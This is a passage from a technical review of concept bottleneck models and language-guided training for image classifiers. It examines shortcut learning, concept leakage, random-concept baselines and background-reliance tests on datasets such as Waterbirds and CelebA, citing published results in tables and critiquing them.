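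Before deletion, the model recognized 78% of the beds, even though it depended on "cat" and the test images contained dogs. The "cat" score was probably high for dogs too.

Across six such shifts, deletion lowered the linear model's average accuracy from 85.0% to 78.1% and the non-linear model's from 84.8% to 83.1%. But both models lost about 6 points when the training tables appeared with dogs and the test tables with cats.

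Overall accuracy partly hides this failure, because the other four classes stay accurate. Anyone who deletes a concept should check the affected class separately.

### Removing concepts and retraining

Retraining the class predictor after deleting a concept lets it use other evidence, but the training images still contain the shortcut. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) proposes CBDebug, which also changes the training data. A user first marks concepts such as "beach" and "forest" as irrelevant to the task. CBDebug then removes them from the model but keeps their scores as estimates of each training image's background.

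It then gives more weight to images that contradict the shortcut. To find them, it trains a small classifier to distinguish real combinations of background scores and class label from combinations with shuffled labels. If η is the estimated probability that a combination comes from the shuffled set, the image's weight is

u = η / (1 − η).

A waterbird in a forest is rare in the real data but common after shuffling. If its η is 0.8, its weight is 4. A waterbird on a beach with an η of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.67. CBDebug also blends pictures of the unwanted concepts into images that fit the shortcut, leaving the labels unchanged. For example, it mixes bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water.

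Six people used the method on post-hoc bottlenecks with text concepts:

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.5% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 61.2% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 66.9% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Removal and retraining with weights | 80.0% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| Removal and retraining with blended images | 64.5% | 25.9% | 86.3% |
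| CBDebug (weights and blended images) | 73.6% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removal alone lowered worst-group performance on both datasets. Ordinary retraining helped a little on Waterbirds, but the model replaced the deleted background concepts with others that it had used less before, such as "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds. After CBDebug, the five strongest concepts for each class all referred to birds. Some are odd choices for waterbirds, such as "orange wings" and "orange nape", so the absence of background concepts doesn't prove that the model now uses sensible anatomical features.

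Most of the gain on Waterbirds came from weighting the images. Text was used to name the shortcut and estimate which images contained it, much as in the methods that remove a background direction from CLIP's vectors. CBDebug's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds averaged 51.9% but varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. Sagawa and colleagues' standard network reached 60.0% without text, though its image encoder was trained on the task, while the bottleneck's encoder stayed fixed.

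When a language model marked the unwanted concepts in place of a user, CBDebug reached 58.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

Bénard and colleagues used the same list of 533 concepts to look at all four Waterbirds groups. In their setup, the training data contained no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. They sorted the concepts in each model into bird concepts, such as "hooked seabird beak", and background concepts, such as "harbor", and then kept only one kind:

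| Model | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all concepts | 61.2% | 22.1% | 99.7% | 88.3% |
| Linear, retrained on bird concepts | 74.5% | 35.2% | 99.6% | 77.3% |
| Linear, retrained on background concepts | 50.1% | 14.6% | 99.6% | 86.9% |
| Non-linear, all concepts | 58.0% | 34.9% | 99.6% | 89.3% |
| Non-linear, background concepts deleted | 97.7% | 11.7% | 100% | 36.1% |
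| Non-linear, retrained on bird concepts | 68.1% | 41.3% | 98.9% | 82.7% |

Deleting the background concepts without retraining made the non-linear model choose landbird far more often. Its accuracy rose to 97.7% for landbirds on water but fell to 36.1% for waterbirds on water. The paper reports that, after the same deletion, the linear model scored 0% on both mismatched groups and 100% on both matching ones. It attributes this to a lack of remaining signal, but a model with no signal would give every image the same class, so those figures may contain an error.

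Retraining on bird concepts alone improved accuracy on both mismatched groups, but the linear model still recognized 77.3% of waterbirds on water and only 35.2% on land, a gap of 42 points. The non-linear model's gap was 41 points. The Waterbirds test set assigns backgrounds independently of the kind of bird, so differences between the birds can't explain gaps this large. The scores for concepts such as "hooked seabird beak" must depend partly on the scenery. Conversely, the linear model with only background concepts still classified half of the landbirds on water correctly, so scores for concepts such as "harbor" probably depend partly on the bird.

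## Whether a named concept detects what its name says

Bénard and colleagues' results suggest that the score for a bird concept such as "webbed feet" can depend on the background. The score may be wrong because it responds to water instead of feet. It can also correctly indicate whether the bird has webbed feet while its exact value carries information about the background, which is an example of leakage.

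### A correct score that carries the background

Suppose a bottleneck sorts waterbirds from landbirds using the single concept "feathers". Every bird has feathers, so this concept should be useless. But the concept predictor outputs a probability, and suppose it is slightly more confident when there is water behind the bird. The class layer can exploit that difference by computing 100 × score − 95, where a positive total means waterbird:

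| Image | "Feathers" score | Total | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull on a lake | 0.97 | 2 | Waterbird |
| Sparrow in a forest | 0.93 | −2 | Landbird |
| Gull in a forest | 0.93 | −2 | Landbird (wrong) |
| Sparrow on a lake | 0.97 | 2 | Waterbird (wrong) |

All four scores correctly indicate feathers, so concept accuracy is 100%. On the Waterbirds training set, the model would classify 95% of the birds correctly using only the background. If a user corrected the score to exactly 1, the total would be 5 for every bird, and the model would classify them all as waterbirds.

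Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez describe the same mechanism with cats and dogs in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Both animals have fur and a tail, but a concept predictor could make "fur" slightly more probable for cats and "tail" slightly more probable for dogs. The class layer can then distinguish cats from dogs just by comparing the two scores.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's score for it and Y the class. Task leakage occurs when

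I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In the example, I(C; Y) is zero because C never varies. If the two classes were equally common and the background matched the class 95% of the time, I(Ĉ; Y) would be about 0.71 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to identify the class. A score can also leak information about a different concept, which Espinosa Zarlenga calls inter-concept leakage.

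### Experiments on leakage

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage occurs even when nothing in the training encourages it. They trained a network on handwritten digits to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. The images contained no fours or fives, so the correct answer for both concepts was always no. The second network should therefore have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

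Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the probability for "is a 4" also gives some information about which other digit is in the picture.

They then replaced the concepts with meaningless ones. Each random concept split the images into two groups by an arbitrary weighted sum of their pixels. The task was again to separate odd from even digits, this time among 0, 1, 6 and 7:

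| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from true yes/no values | Accuracy from predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network working directly from the pixels reached 99%. Probabilities therefore passed on much more information than yes/no values. But a hundred meaningless yes/no values were still quite useful, so high class accuracy is not evidence that the concepts are relevant.

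In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays using a single concept, one of ten features that doctors look for. For comparison, they also predicted the grade from the feature's true value. With the true values, the typical error (root mean square) was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the feature. When they trained the concept and class predictors jointly, the error was only 0.44 to 0.50. It could be lower than with the true values only if the concept score contained information besides the feature. When they trained the concept predictor separately, the errors were much closer to those from the true values.

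Havasi and colleagues tested a direct remedy, which is to pass only yes/no values to the class predictor. They used the 200 bird species and 112 concepts from Koh and colleagues' experiments:

| Concepts passed on as | Training | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Probabilities | Independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Yes/no values | Independent | 68.0% | 79.5% |
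| Yes/no values, each predicted from the earlier ones | Independent | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model almost never got every concept right, but it identified species more accurately than the other three models. Getting every concept right is a strict test, because a model with 97% accuracy per concept and independent errors would get all 112 right only about 3% of the time. Correcting the concepts by hand gives clearer evidence of leakage. The corrections improved the models that used yes/no values but made the joint model worse, because each correction erased information that the class predictor had been using.

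The last row shows that using yes/no values need not reduce accuracy much. Predicting each concept from the earlier ones lets the model learn, for example, that fur and scales don't occur together. If the concept list is incomplete, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed concepts, which they can switch off when a prediction has to be fully explained.

Yes/no values would fix the "feathers" example, but they don't help when the concept predictor uses the wrong cue. If it relies on water to detect webbed feet, it will give a gull in a forest a low score, and rounding that score to "no" doesn't correct the error. Havasi and colleagues also had human labels to train on, whereas a bottleneck that scores phrases with CLIP has no labels for setting the threshold for "yes".

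### Whether leakage is always harmful

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model that has to recognize reptiles without the concept "scales" can be accurate only if information about scales gets through some other way. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts. To encourage this, he trains the model to predict the right class when all concepts are set to their true values.

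He accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general. By contrast, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) calls leakage an instance of shortcut learning. For a bird classifier, what leaks matters more than how much. Leaked information about body shape would still be useful when the bird is in a forest, but leaked information about the lake would be misleading. Both predict the class in the Waterbirds training set, so the mutual information between score and class on that set doesn't distinguish them.

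*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) proposes a penalty that makes each part of the bottleneck keep only the information relevant to its concept. This should remove surplus information, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a network from using water to predict webbed feet.

### Random words as concepts

If a large enough bottleneck can reproduce any linear classifier on the image vector, its phrases shouldn't need to mean anything. Yan, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* by replacing GPT-3's attributes with phrases of one to five words drawn from the whole English vocabulary, such as "boy champagne" and "allied whose acrobat". They scored images against each phrase with CLIP and trained a linear classifier on the scores.

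A classifier using 512 phrases made of random words identified the 200 bird species as accurately as one using 512 attributes from GPT-3. Using 256 phrases made little difference, but with 64 the accuracy for random words fell sharply. Yan and colleagues also tried phrases that all had nearly the same meaning, such as "orange wings" and "lime, navy wings". These gave lower accuracy than random words when there were many phrases and higher accuracy when there were few.

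The reason is geometric. Suppose an image vector has just two coordinates, a for the bird's anatomy and b for the background. Two random phrases might give the scores s₁ = a + b and s₂ = a − b. Neither is a background concept, but

(s₁ − s₂) / 2 = b,

so the class layer can recover the background exactly. It can recover the anatomy just as easily by adding the scores. CLIP's vectors here have 512 coordinates, so 512 phrases pointing in sufficiently different directions preserve everything. Phrases about coloured wings point in similar directions and therefore lose more.

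Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a version of this for random vectors. Take any linear classifier with weights w on image vectors of length d, and try to imitate it using scores along k random directions. The expected squared error is at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d,

where λ_max is the largest variance of the image vectors in any direction. For d = 512, going from no concepts to 256 halves this limit, and 512 concepts bring it to zero.

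This result doesn't come from averaging prompts, as WaffleCLIP's gain does, so a bottleneck with thousands of phrases needs a random-text control even if it never uses a class name.

### Accuracy with five concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues recommend comparing bottlenecks at a small, fixed number of effective concepts. They define this number as the average count of nonzero weights per class:

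NEC = (number of nonzero weights in the class layer) / (number of classes).

They use five as the standard, since a person can check five concepts. These are the accuracies with a CLIP encoder:

| Source of the concept scores | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 25.4% | 18.0% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 31.4% | 52.9% |
| LaBo | 42.0% | 24.3% |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 3.6% | 3.8% |
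| VLG-CBM | 60.4% | 59.7% |

On birds, the label-free bottleneck beat random directions by only 6 points, compared with 35 on ImageNet. This fits the earlier evidence that CLIP is poor at recognizing birds from descriptions of their anatomy. The test is unfair to Yan and colleagues' method, which connects every class to every concept, so the same five concepts have to distinguish all the classes. The other models can choose a different five for each class. Yan and colleagues report 60.3% on birds with 32 concepts in total and a different CLIP encoder.

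Limiting the number of concepts during training also makes explanations more faithful. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in trained bird models, the prediction changed for 49% of images with the label-free bottleneck and 81% with LaBo. An explanation that lists only the top five concepts therefore leaves out much of what determines the prediction.

But the limit of five doesn't always reveal meaningless concepts. With a different image encoder, random directions reached 68.9% on birds, well above the label-free bottleneck's 53.5% and not far below VLG-CBM's 75.8%. Perhaps that encoder already separated the species so well that a few arbitrary directions were enough to tell them apart. The random baseline therefore has to use the same encoder as the model it is compared with.

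A small number of concepts also does not rule out a shortcut. One of the five could be "lake", or it could be "webbed feet" with a score that depends on whether the image shows a lake. None of these experiments changed the background, so they did not test for this.

### Concept labels from vision-language models

Much of VLG-CBM's advantage comes from how it labels concepts. A language model lists visual features for each class, and Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, looks for them in the training images. An image gets the label "webbed feet" if the detector draws a box for that phrase with enough confidence. A new layer then learns to predict these labels. The method also crops images to the boxes, so the layer trains on some features with little around them. It drops phrases that the detector never finds, which helps remove non-visual concepts such as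 "loud music", an example from the label-free bottleneck.

This is closer to what Koh and colleagues did with human labels, but for each image, the detector searches only for features on the list for that image's class. If "webbed feet" is on the list for gulls but not for ducks, every duck gets the label "no", even if its feet are clearly visible. A phrase listed for only one species can therefore become little more than a label for that species, and the layer may learn to recognize the whole bird. That would raise accuracy with five concepts per class even if the concept scores did not depend on the named parts. A developer could test this by swapping the lists between classes, or by running the detector for every phrase on every image.

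Classification accuracy is also a poor test of label quality. With 32 bird attributes, Yan and colleagues got 10.1% accuracy from human yes/no labels and 28.7% from CLIP's scores for human-designed attributes. With all 312 attributes, the figures were 47.4% and 52.6%. They conclude that the human labels are noisier. That may be true, but CLIP scores are continuous and can also carry information about the rest of the image. This extra information could make the scores better for classification even if they are worse at detecting the attributes.

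*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) discusses using vision-language models to label concepts. A fair comparison with human labels should check each concept separately, within a single class, against what is visible in the photograph. If a model labels "webbed feet" correctly only because it recognized a gull, it will also apply the label to gulls whose feet are hidden. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that specialized fields may need concepts that these models don't know or that are hard to put into words.

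### Which part of the image moves the score

If a score for "webbed feet" detects feet, covering the feet should change it. Margeloiu and colleagues checked whether scores depend on the named body part by using saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a score. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird, and for "leg color" they missed the leg. The same happened even when the concept predictor was trained separately, so leakage from joint training doesn't explain it. Margeloiu and colleagues warn that saliency methods may be unsuited to bottlenecks.

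Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, changed the images instead. They covered either the named part or an unrelated one with black and measured the average change in the concept's score:

| Model and images | Named part covered | Unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with human labels, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free bottleneck, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
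| Bottleneck with human labels, everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |

When Raman and colleagues covered parts of birds in photographs, the choice of part made almost no difference to the model's predictions. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail's colour after they covered the tail. They conclude that it inferred the colour from the head or body. Filling the patches with an average colour instead of black confirmed the results.

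The training labels make this behaviour likely. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same labels, so a network can predict the tail by recognizing the species. Raman and colleagues prove more generally that a predictor can be accurate about one concept using only correlated concepts. For example, if every red fruit in a dataset is also round, the network need not learn to distinguish "red" from "round". In Raman and colleagues' experiments, scores became more consistent when the training images contained more combinations of concepts.

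However, the bird test compared one body part with another and did not alter the background. A model that infers webbed feet from a gull's body gives a misleading explanation but may still classify the gull correctly in a forest, whereas a model that infers them from the lake will not. Someone who mainly wants to remove a background shortcut should therefore measure dependence on the background separately from dependence on other body parts.

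### Tying concepts to regions

Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, try to separate the bird from its surroundings before scoring any concepts. In their model, SEG-MIL-CBM, CLIP first selects phrases that fit the image. Grounding DINO draws boxes for them, and a segmentation model cuts out the regions. A network scores the concepts in each region, and the total for a class is

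total = Σ (attention to region i) × (class score of region i).

The attention weights add up to 1, so a user can see how much each region contributed. If the bird and the lake are in different regions, the model can learn to give the lake little weight. These are the results on Waterbirds:

| Model | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free bottleneck | 81.8% | 54.6% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 80.6% | 57.9% |
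| SALF-CBM, which maps each concept's location | 78.9% | 65.1% |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | 85.7% | 72.0% |
| DFR, with no concepts | 94.2% | 92.9% |

SEG-MIL-CBM had the highest worst-group accuracy of the bottlenecks, but it was far below DFR, which retrains a network's last layer using group labels. Eisenberg and colleagues also generated pictures of dogs in snow or jungle, with the background matching the class in 90% of training images. SEG-MIL-CBM reached 87.4% in the worst group on this dataset, compared with 75.6% for a standard network. Global text concepts increased reliance on the background, and worst-group accuracy fell to 46.7% for the label-free bottleneck and 19.3% for the post-hoc one.

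Removing parts of the model shows that the Waterbirds result depends little on what the concepts mean. In these runs, which used another image encoder, the full model's worst-group accuracy was 71.3%. Scoring the whole image as one region gave 68.7%, and weighting all regions equally gave 66.5%. Removing the loss term that ties the concept scores to CLIP's text scores gave 72.0%, a difference within the noise. Text still helped to find the regions, but the gain didn't require the scores to match their names. To check the names, Eisenberg and colleagues compared the top concepts with human bird attributes. The ranking score was 18.4, modestly better than the 11.2 for random attributes.

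Another test measured background reliance directly on 1,000 images. Keeping only the foreground regions raised worst-group accuracy from 70.5% to 78.1%, while keeping only the background lowered it to 30.3%. The model therefore relied mainly on the bird, but the background still caused some errors.

### An audit for a finished bottleneck

None of these tests is enough on its own, but a developer can combine them in a three-step audit that needs no new photographs. The audit uses the bird photographs from which Waterbirds was built, which come with outlines of the birds and the positions of their body parts.

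A first test is to replace the phrases with the same number of random ones and refit the class layer. The replacement has to happen before the scores are computed, because changing the labels on a finished model doesn't change its predictions. The test needs several random draws, both with all concepts and with five per class. If the real phrases don't narrow the accuracy gap between waterbirds on water and on land any more than random ones do, their meaning isn't what reduces the gap. For a model trained on detector labels, the test involves swapping the phrase lists between classes and retraining the concept layer as well as the class layer.

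The next test is to cover the named part. In photographs where the feet are visible, this means covering the feet and recording the change in the "webbed feet" score, then doing the same with an equally large area of another body part. The test should use more than one fill colour, since a black patch is itself an unusual feature.

Finally, change only the background. Cut out each bird, paste it in the same position onto water and onto land, and compute

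B = average of (score on water − score on land) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of that concept's score in training. Zhang and colleagues scaled their corruption shifts in the same way when a model's concepts had no common scale, but here the sign matters too, because it shows which class the background favours. Several backgrounds of each kind are better than one, so that the result doesn't depend on a particular lake.

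Three invented results for "webbed feet", all in standard deviations, show how to read the record:

| Feet covered | Another part covered | Land changed to water | What the score probably detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.1 | The feet |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.1 | The bird as a whole |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | +1.1 | The water |

The second score needs a more accurate name but may be safe to keep. The third is a background concept, regardless of its name, and should be deleted.

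Small shifts also matter if the class layer adds them up. Suppose 100 concepts each rise by only 0.05 standard deviations on water, and each has a weight of 0.5 towards waterbird. Together they add 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 to the class total, enough to move a prediction from 50% to 92%. With 400 birds, and differences that vary by about one standard deviation, the standard error of B is 0.05. This is as large as each shift, so no single shift would stand out. The developer can measure the combined effect by also recording how much the class total changes when the same bird moves from land to water.

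## Training an image model with class descriptions as extra supervision

If a concept bottleneck's score for "webbed feet" depends on water in the image, the problem is usually in the image encoder, and editing the concept list can't fix it. Training with text might fix it, because it can change which features the encoder represents. Early methods used text to show where the subject of a picture is, or to describe settings missing from the training photographs. A more recent method uses descriptions of the classes themselves.

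### Text that marks where to look

Petryk and colleagues call their method GALS, short for Guiding visual Attention with Language Specification. It gives CLIP the phrases "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird" and uses a saliency method to estimate which parts of each training photograph match them. The result is a coarse map A, with values near 1 on the bird and near 0 elsewhere. A separate network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, then learns to classify the birds by minimizing

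class loss + λ × average of |(∂y/∂x)(1 − A)|.

The gradient ∂y/∂x measures how much the network's output y would change if a pixel x changed. Multiplying it by 1 − A penalizes the network for being sensitive to pixels outside the bird.

These are worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and on the version without exceptions, where every training bird has a matching background. The results for the three trained ResNet-50 networks are averages over ten runs:

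| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors | 56.9% | 32.2% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 73.1% | 34.3% |
| ResNet-50 that learns its own attention map, without text | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| GALS | 76.5% | 56.7% |

GALS adds 22.4 points when the background matches the type of bird in every image, so the labels are equally consistent with sorting by bird or by place. It adds only 3.5 points on the standard dataset, where some images break that pattern.

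To test whether the wording matters, Petryk and colleagues kept the same training images and labels, changed the phrases to ones such as "a photo of a landscape", and counted an answer as correct if it matched the background. GALS raised worst-group accuracy on this task too, from 72.9% to 80.2%. A penalty that favoured birds whatever the phrase should have lowered accuracy, because for a sparrow on a lake, the answer that matches the bird is wrong for the background. The validation images had labels for the chosen task, which may have helped steer the network, but the ordinary network had the same advantage.

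This is good evidence that text can steer a model toward a core feature and away from a shortcut. But "a photo of a bird" is the same for both classes, so it isn't a class description. It only helps locate the bird, which a hand-drawn outline would also do. GALS also fails when CLIP can't find the subject, or when the shortcut occupies the same pixels as the subject. Petryk and colleagues give the example of judging a person's age when race is the shortcut.

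### Text that describes a missing setting

Dunlap, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Using Language to Extend to Unseen Domains*, introduced LADS, which uses text to make training examples for a setting without photographs. CLIP stays fixed, and a small network f learns to move each image's vector as if the picture had a different setting. For a waterbird on water, the movement should point the same way as the difference between the text vectors for "a waterbird in the forest" and "a waterbird on the water". If u is the image vector, the loss for this is

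1 − cos(f(u) − u, t_new − t_old),

where t_new and t_old are the two text vectors. A second loss requires CLIP to still recognize the class from the moved vector. A linear classifier then trains on the original and moved vectors together. Projection removes the background direction from an image vector, whereas LADS keeps it and adds examples with the opposite background.

Dunlap and colleagues tested LADS on Waterbirds without exceptions, using CLIP to guess each image's background. They also tried other texts. The accuracies are for test birds on mismatched backgrounds:

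| Settings named in the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (linear classifier on the original vectors) | 62.3% |
| Forest and water | 71.8% |
| Forest and water, reworded | 72.4% |
| A disco and the Supreme Court | 67.8% |
| None, just strings of unrelated words | 56.2% |

LADS gained 9.5 points when the text named the correct backgrounds and 5.5 when it named two irrelevant places, so naming the correct backgrounds accounts for about 4 points. Irrelevant places may help because any change of background makes the classifier depend less on the original one. The 4-point estimate is rough because accuracy without text varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The figures also combine landbirds on water with waterbirds on land, and 78% of those test images show landbirds, so accuracy for waterbirds on land could be much lower than the combined figure.

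The gain was smaller when the shift was in style. A classifier trained on photographs of 200 bird species improved from 64.3% to 66.2% on paintings of them. LADS also depends on CLIP recognizing both the classes and the settings. CLIP was poor at distinguishing handwritten digits from photographed house numbers, and when Dunlap and colleagues trained on one and tested on the other, LADS reached 52.0%, below zero-shot CLIP's 57.3%. They recommend zero-shot CLIP whenever it beats a linear classifier on most classes in the training setting. *LARE* (2024), which introduces a successor, argues that LADS covers only one new setting per prompt and overfits to it.

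### Matching image similarities to description similarities

Neither GALS nor LADS tells a network what a gull looks like. Gowda and colleagues tested a method that does, which they call explicit language guidance. A frozen language model turns the description of each class into a vector. During training, the image network minimizes

class loss + λ × L_align,

L_align = (1/N²) Σ (cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))², summed over all pairs i, j.

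Here N is the number of images in a batch, zᵢ is the vector for image i, and eᵢ is the vector for the description of its class. The loss compares similarities instead of the vectors, so images and texts don't need a shared space like CLIP's. This loss comes from knowledge distillation, where a small network is trained to imitate a larger one.

Suppose the description of gulls has a similarity of 0.8 to that of terns and 0.3 to that of woodpeckers. If photos of a gull and a woodpecker, both in a forest, have image vectors with a similarity of 0.9, the pair adds (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36 to the sum. A gull and a tern whose image vectors have a similarity of 0.7 add only (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.01. Training therefore pushes the vectors of the two forest photos apart, toward the similarity of 0.3 set by the descriptions. With many classes, this could plausibly make the model rely less on the background as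 a shortcut.

Waterbirds has only two classes, so the target is 1 for two birds of the same class and a single number s for two birds of different classes. The descriptions' details about feet and bills reach the network only through s. The target would stay the same if the two descriptions were swapped or replaced with any two texts that are as similar to each other as the descriptions are.

The target also does little to stop the network from relying on the background. In the standard training set, 95% of birds have matching backgrounds, so a network that represented only the background could give the right similarity for about 90% of pairs (0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.905).

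### Passing image features through a language model

Gowda and colleagues' other method, implicit language guidance, uses no descriptions. They place the frozen transformer layers of a small language model between the image encoder and the classifier. One trainable layer converts the image features to the language model's input size, and another converts the output back. The only training signal is the class label. The idea is that layers trained on text might transform image features in a useful way.

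Pang, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier version in *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers*, adding one block of the language model LLaMA to networks trained on ImageNet. For the largest network, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 81.7% on ImageNet, from 23.4% to 26.9% on ImageNet-A, and from 43.5% to 44.3% on ImageNet-R, which contains art and other renditions. In a smaller network, keeping the extra trainable layers but removing the language block preserved about half of the gain on ordinary ImageNet images. They did not report this control for the shifted images in that comparison.

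Pang and colleagues suggest that the block amplifies the informative parts of an image. They found that strong activations matched the outlines of objects better with the block than without it. Gowda and colleagues similarly describe their block as an attention filter, but they feed it each image as a single token, whereas Pang and colleagues use a separate token for each patch. Attention weights tokens against one another, so with only one token it can't select one part of the image over another, such as a bird over the background. The block can still transform the features in other ways.

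### Results on birds and faces

Gowda and colleagues tested both methods on Waterbirds and on a skewed version of CelebA. In the CelebA task, the network classifies faces as male or female, and the training images mostly show blonde women and non-blonde men, so hair colour is a shortcut. These are the results for a ResNet-18:

| Test group | Ordinary training | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
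|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| Waterbirds on water | 77.0% | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Non-blonde men | 94.7% | 96.3% | 97.9% |
| Blonde women | 92.2% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| Blonde men | 56.4% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
| Non-blonde women | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |

Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose by about half, but the networks still misclassified four out of five of them. The shortcut remains dominant.

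Reliance on the background may not have fallen for waterbirds. Their accuracy rose about as much on water as on land, so the gap between backgrounds went from 64.4 points to 65.3 with explicit guidance and 66.7 with implicit guidance. The gap also stayed nearly constant on the logit scale, so low starting accuracy doesn't explain why it failed to shrink. Both methods made the networks more likely to answer "waterbird" or better at recognizing waterbirds on either background. For landbirds, the gap did shrink, from about 55 points to about 50.

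The evidence from CelebA is stronger. The gap between blonde and non-blonde women fell from 64.5 points to 47.5 with explicit guidance and 43.0 with implicit guidance, and the gap for men fell by about 10 points with either type.

Implicit guidance, which uses no descriptions, did better than explicit guidance in three of the four groups that contradict the shortcut. Its lead on waterbirds on land is within the variation between runs, but its lead on non-blonde women is larger. If the content of the descriptions caused the improvement, implicit guidance should have done worse.

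The Waterbirds baseline is also very weak, at 12.5%. Petryk and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 reached 73.1% on its worst group without any text. That network was larger and pretrained on ImageNet, whereas Gowda and colleagues probably trained theirs from scratch. Any gain over the baseline may therefore come from learning to recognize birds slightly better.

Training settings also differed. On these datasets, ordinary training used the optimizer SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, explicit guidance used SGD with 0.03, and implicit guidance used a different optimizer, AdamW, with 0.0001. Sagawa and colleagues showed that such choices can change worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by much more than 8 points, even when training uses no text.

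### Tests with wrong text and scrambled weights

Gowda and colleagues report controls for both methods in an appendix, but none on Waterbirds. For explicit guidance, they gave the classes the wrong descriptions, used only class names, or gave the language model random weights. They ran these controls on CelebA, CIFAR10 and DN4IL, where a network learns the same classes in six image styles, one style after another.

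| Training | CelebA | CIFAR10 | DN4IL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 61.3% | 94.8% | 24.2% |
| Descriptions, language model with random weights | 67.3% | 91.1% | 22.3% |
| Wrong descriptions | 68.9% | 93.1% | 24.8% |
| Class names | 70.0% | 95.0% | 26.3% |
| Correct descriptions | 72.1% | 95.1% | 27.7% |

Gowda and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the content of the text. The DN4IL results fit this conclusion, since wrong descriptions gave less than a fifth of the improvement from correct ones. The CIFAR10 results also fit, since wrong descriptions lowered accuracy, although correct ones raised it by only 0.3 points.

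On CelebA, the only test of a shortcut, wrong descriptions gave 70% of the improvement that correct ones did, and a language model with random weights gave 55%. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on the descriptions' content. The remaining difference is hard to interpret because CelebA has only two classes here. If the researchers swapped the two descriptions, the training target was identical, and the 3.3 points between wrong and correct descriptions must be noise or come from some other difference between the runs. If they mixed up the descriptions image by image, the target conflicted with the class labels, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the text.

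A better control would replace the descriptions with fixed similarity targets of 1 within a class and, for example, 0.5 between classes. If this worked equally well, the benefit would come from pulling images of the same class together, which needs only the labels.

For implicit guidance, the controls changed the language block:

| What sits between encoder and classifier | CelebA |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 61.3% |
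| The two trainable layers only | 62.3% |
| A block with random weights | 57.4% |
| A pretrained block with its weights shuffled | 70.9% |
| The pretrained block | 75.9% |

The extra trainable layers explain almost none of the gain. But shuffling the weights within each part of the block preserved two thirds of the gain, even though it should destroy most of what the block learned from text. The size and spread of the weights evidently matter a lot. The remaining 5 points may come from something the language model learned.

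The choice of optimizer alone doesn't explain the CelebA result. When Gowda and colleagues used AdamW, ordinary training fell to 58.0% and explicit guidance to 62.8%, both far below implicit guidance.

### Texture and shifted images

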